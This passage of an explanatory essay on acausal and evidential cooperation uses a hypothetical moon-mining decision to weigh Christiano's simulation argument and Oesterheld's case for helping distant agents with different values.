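Evidential theorists might join such a scheme because their choice is evidence of what others will do. Christiano thinks causal theorists could have a reason too, since we might be the ones in the simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance we are, that release would be worth 100 to us, and that we would lose 10 by being generous if we were outside. Generosity then has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 8. Christiano points out that the argument depends on how well the simulators can judge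 our intentions, because they would have little reason to trust us if we could look generous and then cheat.

One reader doubted that anyone could predict an alien society's behaviour well enough for the tests to work. Even if someone is testing us, we have to guess what they are looking for. Miners might spare the moon to impress unseen simulators who were looking for efficient miners. The argument is more plausible when applied to civilisations deciding whether to trust each other with a world than as a general reason to be kind.

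### Who gains a reason to spare the moon

Even if Oesterheld's argument is sound, it applies only to agents who already care what happens in places they will never reach. It doesn't apply to Victor, who cares about his family, his friends and the price of ore, because nobody in a distant galaxy can help with any of these.

Suppose a fourth director, Leila, wants the universe to contain as much music as possible, wherever it is, and doesn't care about moons. She would lose 1 unit of value by doing without the ornaments. Somewhere else, an agent who is indifferent to music could spare a great musical civilisation while giving up little, which would be worth 50 units to Leila. Sparing the moon is worthwhile for her if it raises the probability that the agent cooperates by more than 2 percentage points, because 2% of 50 is 1. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, our cooperating had to raise the probability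 that the maximizer cooperated from 25% to 75%. Leila needs much less evidence because she could gain 50 times what she gives up.

A mind that evolved on another planet may not be even 2 percentage points more likely to cooperate given that we do. Oesterheld relies on there being many such agents. If a billion agents were each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate given that we did, we could expect ten million more of them to cooperate. But if each of those ten million does one favour for a recipient chosen at random from a billion, we can expect to receive only a hundredth of a favour. The extra cooperation helps us only if many of these agents promote something we value, which is more likely for a common aim, such as reducing suffering, than for an unusual one.

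We may also have no idea what distant agents want. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out even one small part of human values, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could make a future nearly worthless to us, and the same might be true for distant agents and their values. Oesterheld thinks rough guesses can still do some good, especially if different species have similar values, because an attempt to help one may then help others. Some values rule out cooperation, as with the paperclip and staple maximizers, because when one gives the other steel, it loses as much as the other gains.

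The miners know what the moon species wants, but they also need to know whether it, or someone else who shares its wish, reasons about cooperation as Leila does. If nobody who wants the moon left alone reasons this way, Oesterheld's argument gives Leila no reason to spare it, because excluding agents who don't reason this way wouldn't lead other cooperators to exclude her. On this argument, animals and infants would also matter only if some of the cooperators cared about them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts Oesterheld's paper, lists further work on the idea up to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says the idea isn't currently one of its research priorities.

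A species need not be conscious to give us reasons of this kind. Oesterheld imagines a man called Luca who cares only about conscious experience and thinks that beings in certain other universes reason well but have no experiences. Luca can still have reason to promote their aims, because doing so is evidence that other agents will promote his. Similarly, Leila could have a reason to spare the moon for planners that feel nothing, but no such reason to spare it for a gentle, feeling species that had never thought about cooperation, unless some other cooperator wanted her to.
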